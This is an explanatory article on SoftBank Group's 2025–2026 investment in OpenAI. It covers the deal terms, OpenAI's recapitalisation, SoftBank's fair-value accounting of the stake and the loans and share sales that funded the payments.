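# SoftBank's quarterly results and its OpenAI stake, 2025–2026

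## What SoftBank promised OpenAI, and on what condition

SoftBank Group is a Tokyo-listed investment company that Masayoshi Son founded in 1981 as a software wholesaler and still runs. It controls Arm, the British chip designer, and SoftBank Corp., a Japanese mobile-phone operator that is listed separately and reports its own results. Between April and December 2025, the parent company, SoftBank Group, paid $30 billion for a stake in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and it ended the year with about 11% of the company. Under the purchase agreement, the second and larger payment would have been reduced substantially if OpenAI had not changed its rules for sharing profits.

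SoftBank's financial year runs from April to March and is named after the year it starts, so fiscal 2024 ended on March 31, 2025.

SoftBank holds its OpenAI stake through Vision Fund 2, which invests mostly in private technology companies. Almost all the money at risk in the fund is SoftBank's own. According to SoftBank's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2025), SoftBank committed $63.2 billion of the fund's $65.8 billion. A vehicle for SoftBank's management, which Son controls, committed the other $2.6 billion but had not yet paid in anything. In the older Vision Fund 1, by contrast, outside investors committed $65.5 billion of the $98.6 billion total.

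SoftBank's managers would rather be judged on net asset value (NAV) than on profit. NAV is the value of everything SoftBank holds minus its adjusted net debt. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the same debt divided by the value of the holdings. At the end of March 2025, NAV was 25.7 trillion yen and LTV was 18.0%, which implies holdings of about 31.3 trillion yen and net debt of about 5.6 trillion yen. SoftBank's policy is to keep LTV below 25% in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency, and to hold enough cash to redeem two years' worth of bonds.

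SoftBank accounts for its OpenAI stake, like most of its minority stakes, at "fair value through profit or loss". Each quarter it re-estimates what the stake is worth and records the change as a gain or loss, even though it has sold nothing and received no cash. The rule doesn't apply to companies SoftBank controls, such as Arm, so a rise in Arm's share price increases NAV but not profit.

### The results of May 2025

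On May 13, 2025, SoftBank reported net income of 1,153.3 billion yen for fiscal 2024, after a loss of 227.6 billion yen the year before. It was SoftBank's first annual profit in four years, and OpenAI contributed very little to it.

The investment gains came to 3,701.1 billion yen, nearly all of it on shares in three listed companies: 1,875.9 billion on the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, 1,352.2 billion on T-Mobile US and 434.2 billion on Deutsche Telekom. The Alibaba figure overstates SoftBank's benefit because SoftBank had already taken cash for many of those shares under prepaid forward contracts, which bound it to settle later on terms fixed in advance. As Alibaba's price rose, the contracts lost nearly as much as the shares gained. Derivative losses tied to Alibaba and Deutsche Telekom came to 2,018.4 billion yen, against gains of 2,310.1 billion on the two companies' shares. After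 subtracting those losses, most of the remaining gain came from T-Mobile.

Vision Fund 2 lost 526.5 billion yen over the year. Since its inception, it had turned $60.8 billion of investments into $37.9 billion. OpenAI was one of its better holdings but a small one. The fund had invested $2.2 billion in it since September 2024, and SoftBank later reported a fiscal 2024 gain of $1.0 billion on the stake. OpenAI mattered in the May report because of a promise SoftBank had made on the last day of the financial year.

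### The agreement of March 31, 2025

In its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank said it had agreed to invest up to $40 billion (about 6 trillion yen) in OpenAI Global, LLC, the for-profit company beneath OpenAI's nonprofit parent. It planned to syndicate $10 billion of this to co-investors, so its own investment would be up to $30 billion.

OpenAI was to receive the money in two closings, $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. Both valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money (its pre-money valuation). The full $40 billion would bring that to $300 billion, so SoftBank's $30 billion would buy a tenth of the company. Because the December price was already set, SoftBank would bear any change in OpenAI's value before then, whether a gain or a loss.

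SoftBank would at first receive "convertible interest rights" rather than ordinary shares. These would turn into convertible preferred shares of a new company once OpenAI had restructured. The preferred shares would carry a 1x liquidation preference, which means that in a winding-up or a sale, the holder takes back the amount it invested before ordinary shareholders get anything. If OpenAI later sold for $150 billion, a tenth of that would be $15 billion, but the preference would entitle SoftBank to its full $30 billion, provided there was enough money and nobody ranked ahead of it. Above $300 billion, the preference would add nothing, because a tenth of the price would be worth more than $30 billion. The preference would also end with a stock-market listing, when the preferred shares would convert automatically into common stock.

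The second closing would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI Global completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances that SoftBank did not specify, by early 2026. Otherwise, it would be $10 billion.

A clause on syndication changes the arithmetic. Had OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank would have owed the whole of that $10 billion itself. It could still have brought in co-investors, but their money would not have reduced its own bill. Co-investors did take $2.5 billion of the first closing, which gives these outcomes:

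| | OpenAI recapitalises in time | OpenAI misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First closing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second closing | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total commitment | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |
| SoftBank's outlay with no co-investors at all | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |
| SoftBank's outlay with co-investors as planned | up to $30 billion | $17.5 billion |

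So a missed deadline would have cut the commitment to OpenAI from $40 billion to $20 billion, but SoftBank's own expected spending would have fallen only from $30 billion to $17.5 billion.

### The waterfall

A "waterfall" is the order in which a company pays the people with claims on its payouts. OpenAI's was unusual. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019, short of money for computing power, it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, describes how investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. Any remaining profit went to the nonprofit, which also held a capped stake. OpenAI had no obligation to make a profit and could put all its cash back into research.

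The earliest investors' returns were capped at 100 times their money, according to TIME, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Recapitalising the waterfall meant swapping all these claims for shares, which have no cap and can be valued and sold in the usual way.

An investor committing $30 billion would understandably want that. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in the same letter that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

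### Nonprofit control, and two attorneys general

OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have ended both the nonprofit's oversight and the caps. OpenAI still planned to remove the caps, but on May 5, 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder (OpenAI, 2025). The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Some of the press took this to mean that OpenAI had given up on becoming a for-profit business, and at SoftBank's results briefing eight days later, reporters kept asking whether the investment still stood.

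SoftBank's condition was about who gets the profits, not who controls the board. In its May 5 announcement, OpenAI also promised to replace the capped-profit arrangement with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which is more or less what SoftBank needed. OpenAI had not yet met the condition but still could. The Decoder (2025), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion.

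Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's chief financial officer, was relaxed about the possible cut to $20 billion in SoftBank's *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. He said that nothing had yet changed to trigger it and that the direction was one SoftBank had expected. If the cut did happen, he said, $20 billion was still a large sum and the relationship with OpenAI would be the same. He acknowledged that other parties might intervene in the reorganisation, that it might not go smoothly, and that SoftBank had no control over this.

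Critics of OpenAI also objected to the half of the plan that had survived, the removal of the profit caps. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI staff, lawyers and advocacy groups, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the removal, previously rumoured, was now explicit. It argued that this would give investors a potentially extraordinary amount of future wealth that had belonged to the public.

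Those two officials were best placed to intervene. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, almost six months before SoftBank signed, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI needed both of them to decide not to fight the plan in court.

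Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told TIME that the funding deadline may have been designed to "artificially put pressure" on the attorneys general to rush. In response, OpenAI referred the magazine to a blog post about its corporate structure.

There is one awkward fact for OpenAI here, which is that its own lawyers had put the condition in front of Bonta. The letter in which they told him that its funding depended on near-term changes went on to say that, if OpenAI could not compete with better-funded rivals, its ability to ensure beneficial AI would suffer. One can read that as a plain statement of need. A regulator might also hear it as a reason to hurry. By September PYMNTS was reporting that roughly $19 billion of equity hung on the restructuring, close to the $20 billion that SoftBank's terms imply, and that OpenAI could lose access to the money or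 see part of it turn into debt. (SoftBank's published terms contain no conversion into debt, so that risk may have come from another investor's contract.)

Neither official complained of pressure when announcing the outcome. Jennings spoke of a "long and intensive negotiation", and Bonta, in the statement TIME quoted, talked about the concessions he had won. Jennings's review took more than a year, which does not look rushed, though it finished two months before the deadline.

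### The recapitalisation of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, Jennings issued a statement of no objection, Bonta said he would not oppose the plan in court, and OpenAI completed its recapitalisation. Microsoft, OpenAI's earliest big investor, could also have blocked the change, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Microsoft agreed in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth $130 billion in place of its claim on everything above the caps. Investors, including Vision Fund 2, became shareholders of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC.

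SoftBank got the uncapped shares it had asked for, but shareholders' interests do not always come first at OpenAI. Under commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice obtained, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay.

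Johnston questioned the nonprofit's control, pointing out to TIME that nearly the same people sit on both boards and saying it was hard to see how "the power to fire yourself" amounted to meaningful control. As of September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who served on the nonprofit's board alone. The agreements require a second, and OpenAI had about a month left to name one.

### From $40 billion to $41 billion

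The first closing took place on April 15, 2025. Co-investors supplied $1.5 billion of the $10 billion, and Vision Fund 2 supplied the other $8.5 billion, which SoftBank had borrowed from banks. The fund had 90 days to transfer up to $1 billion more to co-investors. It had transferred the full amount by the end of May, reducing its share to $7.5 billion. SoftBank's *Toward the ASI Era*, part of its annual report for 2025, therefore listed a planned December investment of up to $22.5 billion of its own money.

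Co-investors wanted to invest more than SoftBank had set aside for them. On August 4, SoftBank and OpenAI amended the agreement to raise the ceiling from $40 billion to $41 billion, with the extra $1 billion for co-investors only, according to a footnote in SoftBank's *Q3 FY2025 Earnings Results* (2026). SoftBank's own maximum stayed at $30 billion.

Because the recapitalisation was complete, the second closing was for the larger amount. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) dates it to December 26, 2025. Of the $31 billion invested at this closing, Vision Fund 2 paid $22.5 billion and co-investors paid $8.5 billion. Over both closings, SoftBank invested $30 billion and the co-investors $11 billion.

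SoftBank spent a total of $34.6 billion on its stake of about 11% in OpenAI. This includes the $30 billion, $2.2 billion from fiscal 2024 and, by subtraction, about $2.4 billion of other purchases between April and December 2025. SoftBank made the December payment at the March valuation of $260 billion before new money, although OpenAI's valuation had reached $500 billion by the time of the recapitalisation.

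## How OpenAI's rising valuation became SoftBank's profit

SoftBank's net income for fiscal 2025, the year to March 31, 2026, was 5,002.3 billion yen, more than four times the previous year's. Its gain on OpenAI was 6,730.4 billion yen, which exceeded its total pre-tax profit of 6,134.9 billion yen. Almost all of that gain was unrealised and brought in no cash.

| Fiscal 2025 | Net income (billion yen) | Gain on OpenAI (billion yen) | Gain on OpenAI ($ billion) |
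|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 421.8 | none | none |
| July–September | 2,502.2 | 2,156.7 | 14.6 |
| October–December | 248.6 | 639.8 | 4.2 |
| January–March | 1,829.6 | 3,933.9 | 25.2 |
| Full year | 5,002.3 | 6,730.4 | 44.0 |

Some of the quarterly figures come from subtracting one cumulative total from the next, so the columns may not add up exactly.

### Four quarters

SoftBank booked no gain on OpenAI in April–June because OpenAI's latest price was still the one SoftBank had agreed in March. The quarter's profit came from other sources. Vision Fund 1 gained about $3.5 billion, with the South Korean online retailer Coupang a big contributor, according to the August briefing (*Q1 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Vision Fund 2 gained about $0.8 billion, helped by Symbotic, which makes warehouse robots. The yen also strengthened from about 150 per dollar to 145. SoftBank's parent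 company owes far more in foreign currency than it holds in foreign cash and loans, so a stronger yen reduces its debts in yen terms and adds to profit.

In July–September, as OpenAI's valuation rose toward $500 billion, SoftBank's profit was twelve times the average analyst forecast, which DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank Group's Q2 profit doubles to $16.6b on OpenAI gains* puts at 207 billion yen. SoftBank's Nvidia shares also helped, gaining 339.1 billion yen between April and October, when it sold them.

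Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) uses "record" for the six months from April to September, when SoftBank earned 2,924 billion yen, its highest profit for a first half. The July–September quarter was SoftBank's best since 2022, but not its best ever, according to the stock-news site Parameter.

Profit fell to 248.6 billion yen in October–December but was still better than a year earlier, when SoftBank lost 369.2 billion yen (Munene, *SoftBank Returns to Profit in Q4 as OpenAI Valuation Boosts Investment Gains*). The Vision Funds gained $4.2 billion on OpenAI but only $2.4 billion overall. Vision Fund 2 gained $6.3 billion, while Vision Fund 1 lost $4.0 billion, nearly all of it on companies it still owned. Rounding and the small Latin America fund account for the remaining $0.1 billion. T-Mobile's share price also fell 15% over the quarter, reducing the value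 of the shares SoftBank kept by about $1.0 billion.

The largest gain came in January–March 2026. On February 27, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, and revalued the shares it already owned. Analysts had expected a quarterly profit of 235.7 billion yen, according to the Financial Times' *SoftBank profits surge on $25bn gain for OpenAI stake*, and SoftBank reported nearly eight times that amount.

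Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) called the gains elsewhere in the portfolio "lackluster", but SoftBank's other investments lost money overall. Its investment gains for the quarter totaled 3,066.2 billion yen, 867.7 billion less than its gain on OpenAI alone. Vision Fund 1's gain for the fiscal year fell from 746.0 billion yen at the end of December to 50.3 billion by the end of the fiscal year.

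SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $79.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, against a cost of $34.6 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz attributed the whole $45.0 billion difference to that year, but $1.0 billion of it dates from the year before.

SoftBank's annual net profit was the highest any Japanese company had reported, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group’s FY 2025 Net Profit Hits Japan Record* (2026). (Toyota still holds the record for operating profit, at 5,352.9 billion yen.) It beat the previous record, SoftBank's own 4,987.9 billion yen in fiscal 2020, by about 14 billion yen, a thin margin for a profit based on an estimate. If SoftBank had valued its OpenAI stake just 1% lower, its pre-tax gains would have been some 127 billion yen lower, before Son's share of the fund, and it would not have set the record.

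According to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026), SoftBank also booked a one-off gain of 159.8 billion yen on giving up control of the subsidiary through which Vision Fund 2 had bought its April 2025 interest in OpenAI. Vision Fund 2 exchanged the subsidiary for preferred shares when OpenAI recapitalised. The gain is not included in the 6,730.4 billion yen, and before tax it was about eleven times the margin by which SoftBank beat its record.

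### Gains on shares SoftBank had not yet bought

SoftBank made most of its July–September gain on OpenAI shares it did not yet own. The March 2025 agreement had fixed the price of the shares it would buy in December. This made the agreement a forward contract, which SoftBank had to revalue each quarter just like a shareholding.

Suppose an investor agrees in March to buy a share for $100 in December. By September the share is worth $150, so the agreement is worth about $50. Under fair-value accounting, the investor reports that $50 as profit in September, before paying for the share. If the share had fallen to $70, the investor would have reported a loss of $30.

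SoftBank had a contract to buy $22.5 billion of OpenAI shares, which gained about $12.0 billion in value before SoftBank exercised it. From the start of the fiscal year to the end of December, the shares SoftBank owned outright gained only about $6.8 billion. Unless that cumulative gain was higher in September, at least $7.8 billion of the $14.6 billion gain in July–September must have come from the contract.

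SoftBank's parent company signed the original agreement, but in September it decided to make the December purchase through Vision Fund 2 and transferred the purchase right to the fund. The two negotiated a price with reference to an independent firm's valuation. The transfer split the gains between two reporting segments without changing the total. Gains up to the transfer, 264.9 billion yen (about $1.8 billion), appear in the holding-company segment, and later gains appear in the Vision Funds segment.

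The March agreement originally protected SoftBank by letting it invest less if OpenAI failed to restructure. Once the shares were worth much more than the agreed price, investing less would have meant giving up part of a profitable purchase. In October, SoftBank and OpenAI amended the agreement so that SoftBank could invest the full $22.5 billion whether or not "certain conditions" were satisfied. SoftBank's accounts don't name the conditions, but the recapitalisation was probably one of them.

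On December 26, SoftBank paid the $22.5 billion and entered the new shares in its accounts at $34.5 billion, the price it paid plus the $12.0 billion value of the contract. It recorded no new profit that day because it had already reported the $12.0 billion as profit.

SoftBank's OpenAI shares were worth 53% more than it had paid for them, although OpenAI's headline valuation had risen 92%, from $260 billion to $500 billion. Part of the gap arises because the $260 billion excluded the new investors' money, which made the company more valuable without making each share worth more.

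### From $34.6 billion to $54.4 billion

At the end of December 2025, SoftBank valued its stake at $54.4 billion. The steps from cost to value were:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Invested in fiscal 2024 | 2.2 |
| Invested in April–December 2025 | 32.4 |
| **Total cost** | **34.6** |
| Gain in fiscal 2024 | 1.0 |
| Gain in July–September 2025 | 14.6 |
| Gain in October–December 2025 | 4.2 |
| **Fair value at December 31, 2025** | **54.4** |

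SoftBank had gained $18.8 billion on OpenAI in fiscal 2025 up to that point. About $12.0 billion came through the forward contract and the rest from shares SoftBank already held. Vision Fund 2 booked $17.0 billion of the total, and the holding-company segment booked the other $1.8 billion.

The $32.4 billion invested in those nine months is $2.4 billion more than SoftBank's $30 billion commitment. (SoftBank's cash-flow figures show $33.5 billion, apparently because they include the $1 billion that it later passed to co-investors.) SoftBank probably spent the extra $2.4 billion on shares bought from OpenAI's employees. Parameter reported that SoftBank was among the buyers when employees sold shares at the $500 billion valuation. SoftBank's accounts also suggest this, because they show that Vision Fund 2 holds both common and preferred shares. At the recapitalisation, units in the employees'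 vehicle became common shares, while the interests SoftBank had bought from OpenAI became preferred shares. SoftBank Group's *半期報告書*, its half-year filing in Japan, also counts the employees' share vehicle as part of "OpenAI". None of these sources gives the amount spent on employees' shares, and SoftBank may have bought some of the common shares in fiscal 2024.

OpenAI accounted for 2,796.5 billion of SoftBank's 4,220.3 billion yen in investment gains in the nine months to December, or about two thirds, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group’s Net Profit Grows Fivefold in April-Dec* (2026). By the end of March, OpenAI's share of the gains had risen to 92%.

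Gains on OpenAI offset most of Vision Fund 2's losses on its other investments. From its start to the end of December, the fund had turned $95.2 billion of investments into $92.7 billion, a loss of $2.5 billion. Without OpenAI, it would have turned roughly $60 billion into $38 billion, a loss of between $20 billion and $22 billion, depending on whether the price the fund paid its parent for the forward contract counts as an investment cost.

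The gain in January–March lifted the value of Vision Fund 2 well above cost, and some of the benefit went to Son. He co-invests in the fund through a vehicle whose interest was worth nothing in December. For the full year, SoftBank allocated 489.7 billion yen of the fund's profits to that vehicle and deducted the sum from its own profit.

### How SoftBank values an unlisted company

OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so SoftBank has to estimate their value. *Financial Report 2026* sets out the order in which SoftBank tries different valuation methods. For a listed company, it uses the market price. For an unlisted one, it starts with the price in a recent funding round or a recent sale between independent parties, then adjusts for how the market and the company have performed since. If there has been no recent deal, it either compares the company with similar listed businesses, for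 example by applying their ratio of value to revenue, or forecasts the company's cash flows and discounts them to the present. It then divides the total among the classes of shares, because a preferred share with a right to be repaid first can be worth more than a common one.

SoftBank values its OpenAI stake from recent transactions. At the end of March 2026, the stake was worth about 12.7 trillion yen. SoftBank valued 14.2 trillion yen of holdings purely from recent transactions, and no other category was large enough to include the stake.

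SoftBank also valued its OpenAI stake very close to the deal prices, apparently adding nothing and taking off very little. It owned about 11% of the company. At a $500 billion valuation, that was worth $55 billion, and SoftBank recorded $54.4 billion in its December accounts. In March, 11% of $730 billion was $80.3 billion, and SoftBank recorded $79.6 billion.

But SoftBank helped to set those prices. By Parameter's account, it was one of the buyers at $500 billion, and it committed $30 billion at $730 billion. An investor that already owns a large stake has a reason to tolerate a high price on its next purchase. If the $730 billion valuation was 10% too high, SoftBank would overpay by about $2.7 billion on its new shares, but it would record about $7.2 billion of extra profit on the shares it already owned. This incentive is stronger for a smaller purchase. On $2.4 billion of employees'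 shares, a price 10% too high would cost SoftBank about $0.2 billion and add almost $5 billion to the December value of its stake.

The timing adds to the concern, because SoftBank reported the $25.2 billion gain for the quarter that ended on March 31 but did not make its first payment at the new valuation until April 1.

Still, SoftBank would be overpaying in cash for a profit that exists only on paper, so inflating the price would be an expensive way to improve its results, especially on a $30 billion purchase. SoftBank's figures are more credible where other investors paid the same price with their own money, as the other buyers of employees' shares did, though less so if those investors also held large stakes that they wanted marked up.

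SoftBank defends its valuations by pointing to how it produces them. Each quarter, a team at SB Investment Advisers, the SoftBank subsidiary that manages Vision Fund 1, prepares the valuations under international accounting rules and private-equity industry guidelines. The team may hire outside specialists for complex cases. A valuation and risk committee then reviews the method, assumptions and results, and the board of SB Global Advisers, which manages Vision Fund 2, gives final approval.

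All these bodies belong to SoftBank, although an independent auditor also examines the annual accounts. Such checks can catch mistakes in how an analyst applies the method, but they are much less useful when the deal price is inflated, because the method starts from that price. They also cannot show that SoftBank could sell its $79.6 billion stake at the price other investors paid for much smaller ones.

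### What profit leaves out

Net income also makes OpenAI look more dominant within SoftBank than it is. It includes changes in OpenAI's valuation, but for Arm it includes only earnings. Changes in Arm's share price count only towards net asset value (NAV).

In April–June 2025, SoftBank's net asset value (NAV) rose by 6.7 trillion yen, from 25.7 trillion to 32.4 trillion, mainly because Arm's shares went up, but its net income was only 0.4 trillion yen.

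Over the full year, NAV rose by 14.4 trillion yen to a record 40.1 trillion. SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* attributes the increase to Arm and OpenAI. The gain on OpenAI equals a little under half of that increase, compared with 92% of the investment gains in the profit figures. This comparison is rough because exchange rates and Son's share of Vision Fund 2 also affect NAV. In the same review, Goto, the chief financial officer, wrote that accounting profit alone gives "an incomplete picture".

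Goto had been less careful about the distinction in February. According to Newsday, he told reporters that the gains were coming from a variety of investments, including Arm, and not just from OpenAI. That fairly describes NAV, but Arm's business contributed about 1% of the profit he was presenting, or 43.4 billion yen of the 4,169.2 billion that SoftBank earned before tax in the nine months to December.

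## How SoftBank raised the money

SoftBank raised the cash to pay for its OpenAI shares by selling shares in other companies and by borrowing. Its gains on OpenAI brought in no cash. SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Earnings Results Investor Briefing* (2026) reports net income of 3,172.7 billion yen for April–December 2025, but a net operating cash outflow of 119.0 billion yen. Over the same nine months, Vision Fund 2 paid $33.5 billion for OpenAI shares.

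### The April payment and Son's guarantee

SoftBank paid for the first closing with a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to repay with longer-term borrowing or asset sales. It borrowed $15 billion in April 2025, with $8.5 billion for OpenAI and $6.5 billion to buy Ampere, an American chip designer. Mizuho led the loan and 20 lenders joined, according to IFR, a trade publication. A dozen of them together supplied $11.45 billion. Goto wrote in *Message from Our CFO* (2025) that SoftBank had the money two weeks after announcing the OpenAI investment, while American tariff policy was unsettling markets.

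SoftBank then lent the $8.5 billion to Vision Fund 2, and Son personally guaranteed 17.25% of that internal loan, or about $1.5 billion. This matches the share of equity he holds in most of the fund's private investments under a co-investment programme dating from 2021. SoftBank holds the other 82.75%, plus preferred equity.

Son had not paid for this interest. At the end of December 2025 he owed SoftBank $3.1 billion for it, made up of a price of $2.9 billion and a premium of $0.4 billion, less $0.2 billion of returned capital. He would share in any profit on the April investment, but the guarantee also exposed him to a loss if the fund could not repay SoftBank. For fiscal 2025, SoftBank allocated 489.7 billion yen of profit to his vehicle, slightly more than the 486.8 billion yen he owed in December.

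On SoftBank's November 2025 call, a participant brought up Son's interest and asked why the OpenAI investment had gone through the fund rather than the parent company. According to SoftBank Group's *FY25Q2 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025), Goto replied that a minority stake in a private company suited the fund's mandate and that the board had confirmed the decision. Another participant asked whether SoftBank would lend the fund the $22.5 billion for the December closing. Goto said only that SoftBank would provide capital to the fund. If he meant equity rather than a loan, Son had no second loan to guarantee.

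### Selling other holdings

In October 2025 SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, as Jiji Press reported. About $2.3 billion of the shares belonged to SB Northstar, an asset-management subsidiary in which Son owns a third.

A participant on the November call asked whether SoftBank had sold because it was worried about circular investment among OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle. Goto said the sale was to fund SoftBank's various initiatives, "especially our significant $30 billion investment in OpenAI", and reflected no change in its view of Nvidia. He added that SoftBank was selling assets because raising all the money through debt would worsen its LTV.

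SoftBank raised more than twice as much from T-Mobile US shares as from Nvidia shares. Between April and December 2025 it sold 56.9 million T-Mobile shares, two thirds of its holding, for $12.7 billion, or about $223 each. In January 2026 it sold another 12.5 million for $2.3 billion, or about $184 each. The share price had been $267 at the end of March 2025, so SoftBank was selling as the price fell. It also raised $2.7 billion by selling its Deutsche Telekom shares.

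Goto's explanation for the sales is plausible, given the sums involved. But SoftBank replaced shares it could sell on any trading day with shares that had no public market.

### Borrowing against Arm, and from bondholders

SoftBank's largest loan in those nine months was a margin loan against its shares in Arm, which means the lenders can demand more collateral or early repayment if the shares fall far enough. The limit had been $13.5 billion since December 2024, and SoftBank had left $5.0 billion of it undrawn at the end of March 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Consolidated Financial Report For the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2025* (2025). By November the lenders had raised the limit to $20 billion, and by the end of December SoftBank had drawn all of it.

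Goto said SoftBank had pledged no extra Arm shares for the increase because the existing pledge had "sufficient value and headroom". SoftBank avoided tying up more of its best asset, but each pledged share now backed almost 50% more debt. SoftBank also increased a similar loan against its shares in SoftBank Corp., the mobile-phone operator, by 0.4 trillion yen to 1.2 trillion yen.

SoftBank also issued 2.4 trillion yen of bonds, including 600 billion yen of bonds for Japanese retail investors in May and dollar and euro notes in July. The July notes raised $2.2 billion at interest rates of 6.5% to 7.5% and 1.7 billion euros at 5.25% to 6.375%, according to FilingReader's *Softbank issues USD and EUR-denominated senior notes* (2025).

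In the autumn SoftBank turned to hybrid notes, which have some features of equity. FilingReader's *Softbank Group finalizes terms for ¥200bn hybrid bond* (2025) describes 35-year notes that pay 4.556% interest for the first five years, though SoftBank may postpone interest payments. SoftBank Group's *Issuance of Foreign Currency-denominated Hybrid Notes* covers a further $2.0 billion of notes, at initial rates of 7.625% and 8.25%, and some notes in euros.

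The main flows of cash for April–December 2025 were as follows. Figures marked "about" are conversions from yen at the period's average exchange rate.

| Money in | $ billion | Money out | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile shares | 12.7 | OpenAI | 33.5 |
| Nvidia shares, excluding SB Northstar's | 3.5 | Ampere, net of its cash | 5.9 |
| Deutsche Telekom shares | 2.7 | Intel shares | 2.0 |
| Bonds | about 16 | Repayment of bonds | about 5 |
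| Loan against Arm shares | 11.5 | Repayment of OpenAI bridge loan | 3.0 |
| Bridge loan for OpenAI | 8.5 | Repayment of bank credit lines | about 11 |
| Bridge loan for Ampere | 6.5 | | |
| Bank credit lines | about 6 | | |
| Loan against SoftBank Corp. shares | about 3 | | |

Before interest, dividends and taxes, SoftBank took in $9 billion to $10 billion more than it paid out. The parent company and its intermediate holding companies alone paid 454.3 billion yen (about $3 billion) in income taxes.

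The April bridge loan is the only source of cash that can be matched to OpenAI. SoftBank's figures show no separate bridge loan for the December closing, so the $22.5 billion must have come from its general pool of cash. New debt added about $32 billion to that pool after repayments, more than the roughly $19 billion from the share sales in the table.

### LTV and the cost of interest

SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio fell from 18.0% in March 2025 to 17.0% in June and 16.5% in September, then jumped to 20.6% in December. The timing of its spending explains much of this. SoftBank invested $8.3 billion in April–June, $3.2 billion in July–September and $32.3 billion in October–December, according to AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*. Higher valuations, including OpenAI's, therefore lowered the September ratio before SoftBank had paid for most of its OpenAI shares.

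By March 2026 LTV was back to 17.0%, although SoftBank's net debt had grown over the year from 5.6 trillion yen to about 8.2 trillion, as implied by its NAV and LTV. The ratio fell because the value of SoftBank's holdings grew faster than its debt, helped by the 3.9 trillion yen gain on OpenAI in January–March.

SoftBank also seems to leave some of its borrowing out of LTV. In his review of fiscal 2025, Goto listed loans against SoftBank's holdings among the ways to improve LTV. An ordinary loan would not improve it, because debt and cash would rise by the same amount and leave net debt unchanged. Loans against holdings would improve LTV only if SoftBank excluded them from net debt and, presumably, subtracted the same amount from the value of the pledged shares. If so, SoftBank could have a low LTV and still have a large amount of margin debt.

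SoftBank's parent company and its financing subsidiaries paid 418.0 billion yen of interest for April–December 2025, 87.0 billion yen (26%) more than a year earlier. Their debt grew by 43% over the nine months, to 15.6 trillion yen, but much of the new debt came too late to add a full nine months of interest. Interest was roughly 4.2% a year on the average balance, well below the rate SoftBank was paying on its new dollar bonds.

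Goto expects interest costs to rise again in fiscal 2026, but wrote in SoftBank Group's review that they would not have a major impact on its business model. He argues that interest is the cost of SoftBank's investment capital, and that returns on investments such as Alibaba and Arm have far exceeded it. Returns on OpenAI may exceed it too, but SoftBank must pay interest in cash every year, and it gets cash from its OpenAI shares only if it sells them or borrows against them.

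### The next $30 billion

On February 27, 2026, two weeks after its December-quarter results, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three $10 billion payments, due on April 1, July 1 and October 1. The later payments could fall due sooner if OpenAI listed its shares before then. The deal would take SoftBank's total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake from about 11% to about 13%. SoftBank was paying almost as much for the extra two percentage points as it had for the first 11, though it also needed some of the new shares to offset dilution.

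SoftBank again started with a bridge loan, this time a much bigger one. On March 27 it signed a $40 billion loan with JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Mizuho Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and MUFG Bank. The loan was unsecured and due to mature on March 25, 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank could also use the money for general corporate purposes. In July, 21 more lenders joined, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026).

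Goto defends this approach by arguing that the best time to sell an asset is rarely when an investment has to be paid for. A bridge loan gives SoftBank time to choose when to sell, but the company had less than a year to replace up to $40 billion.

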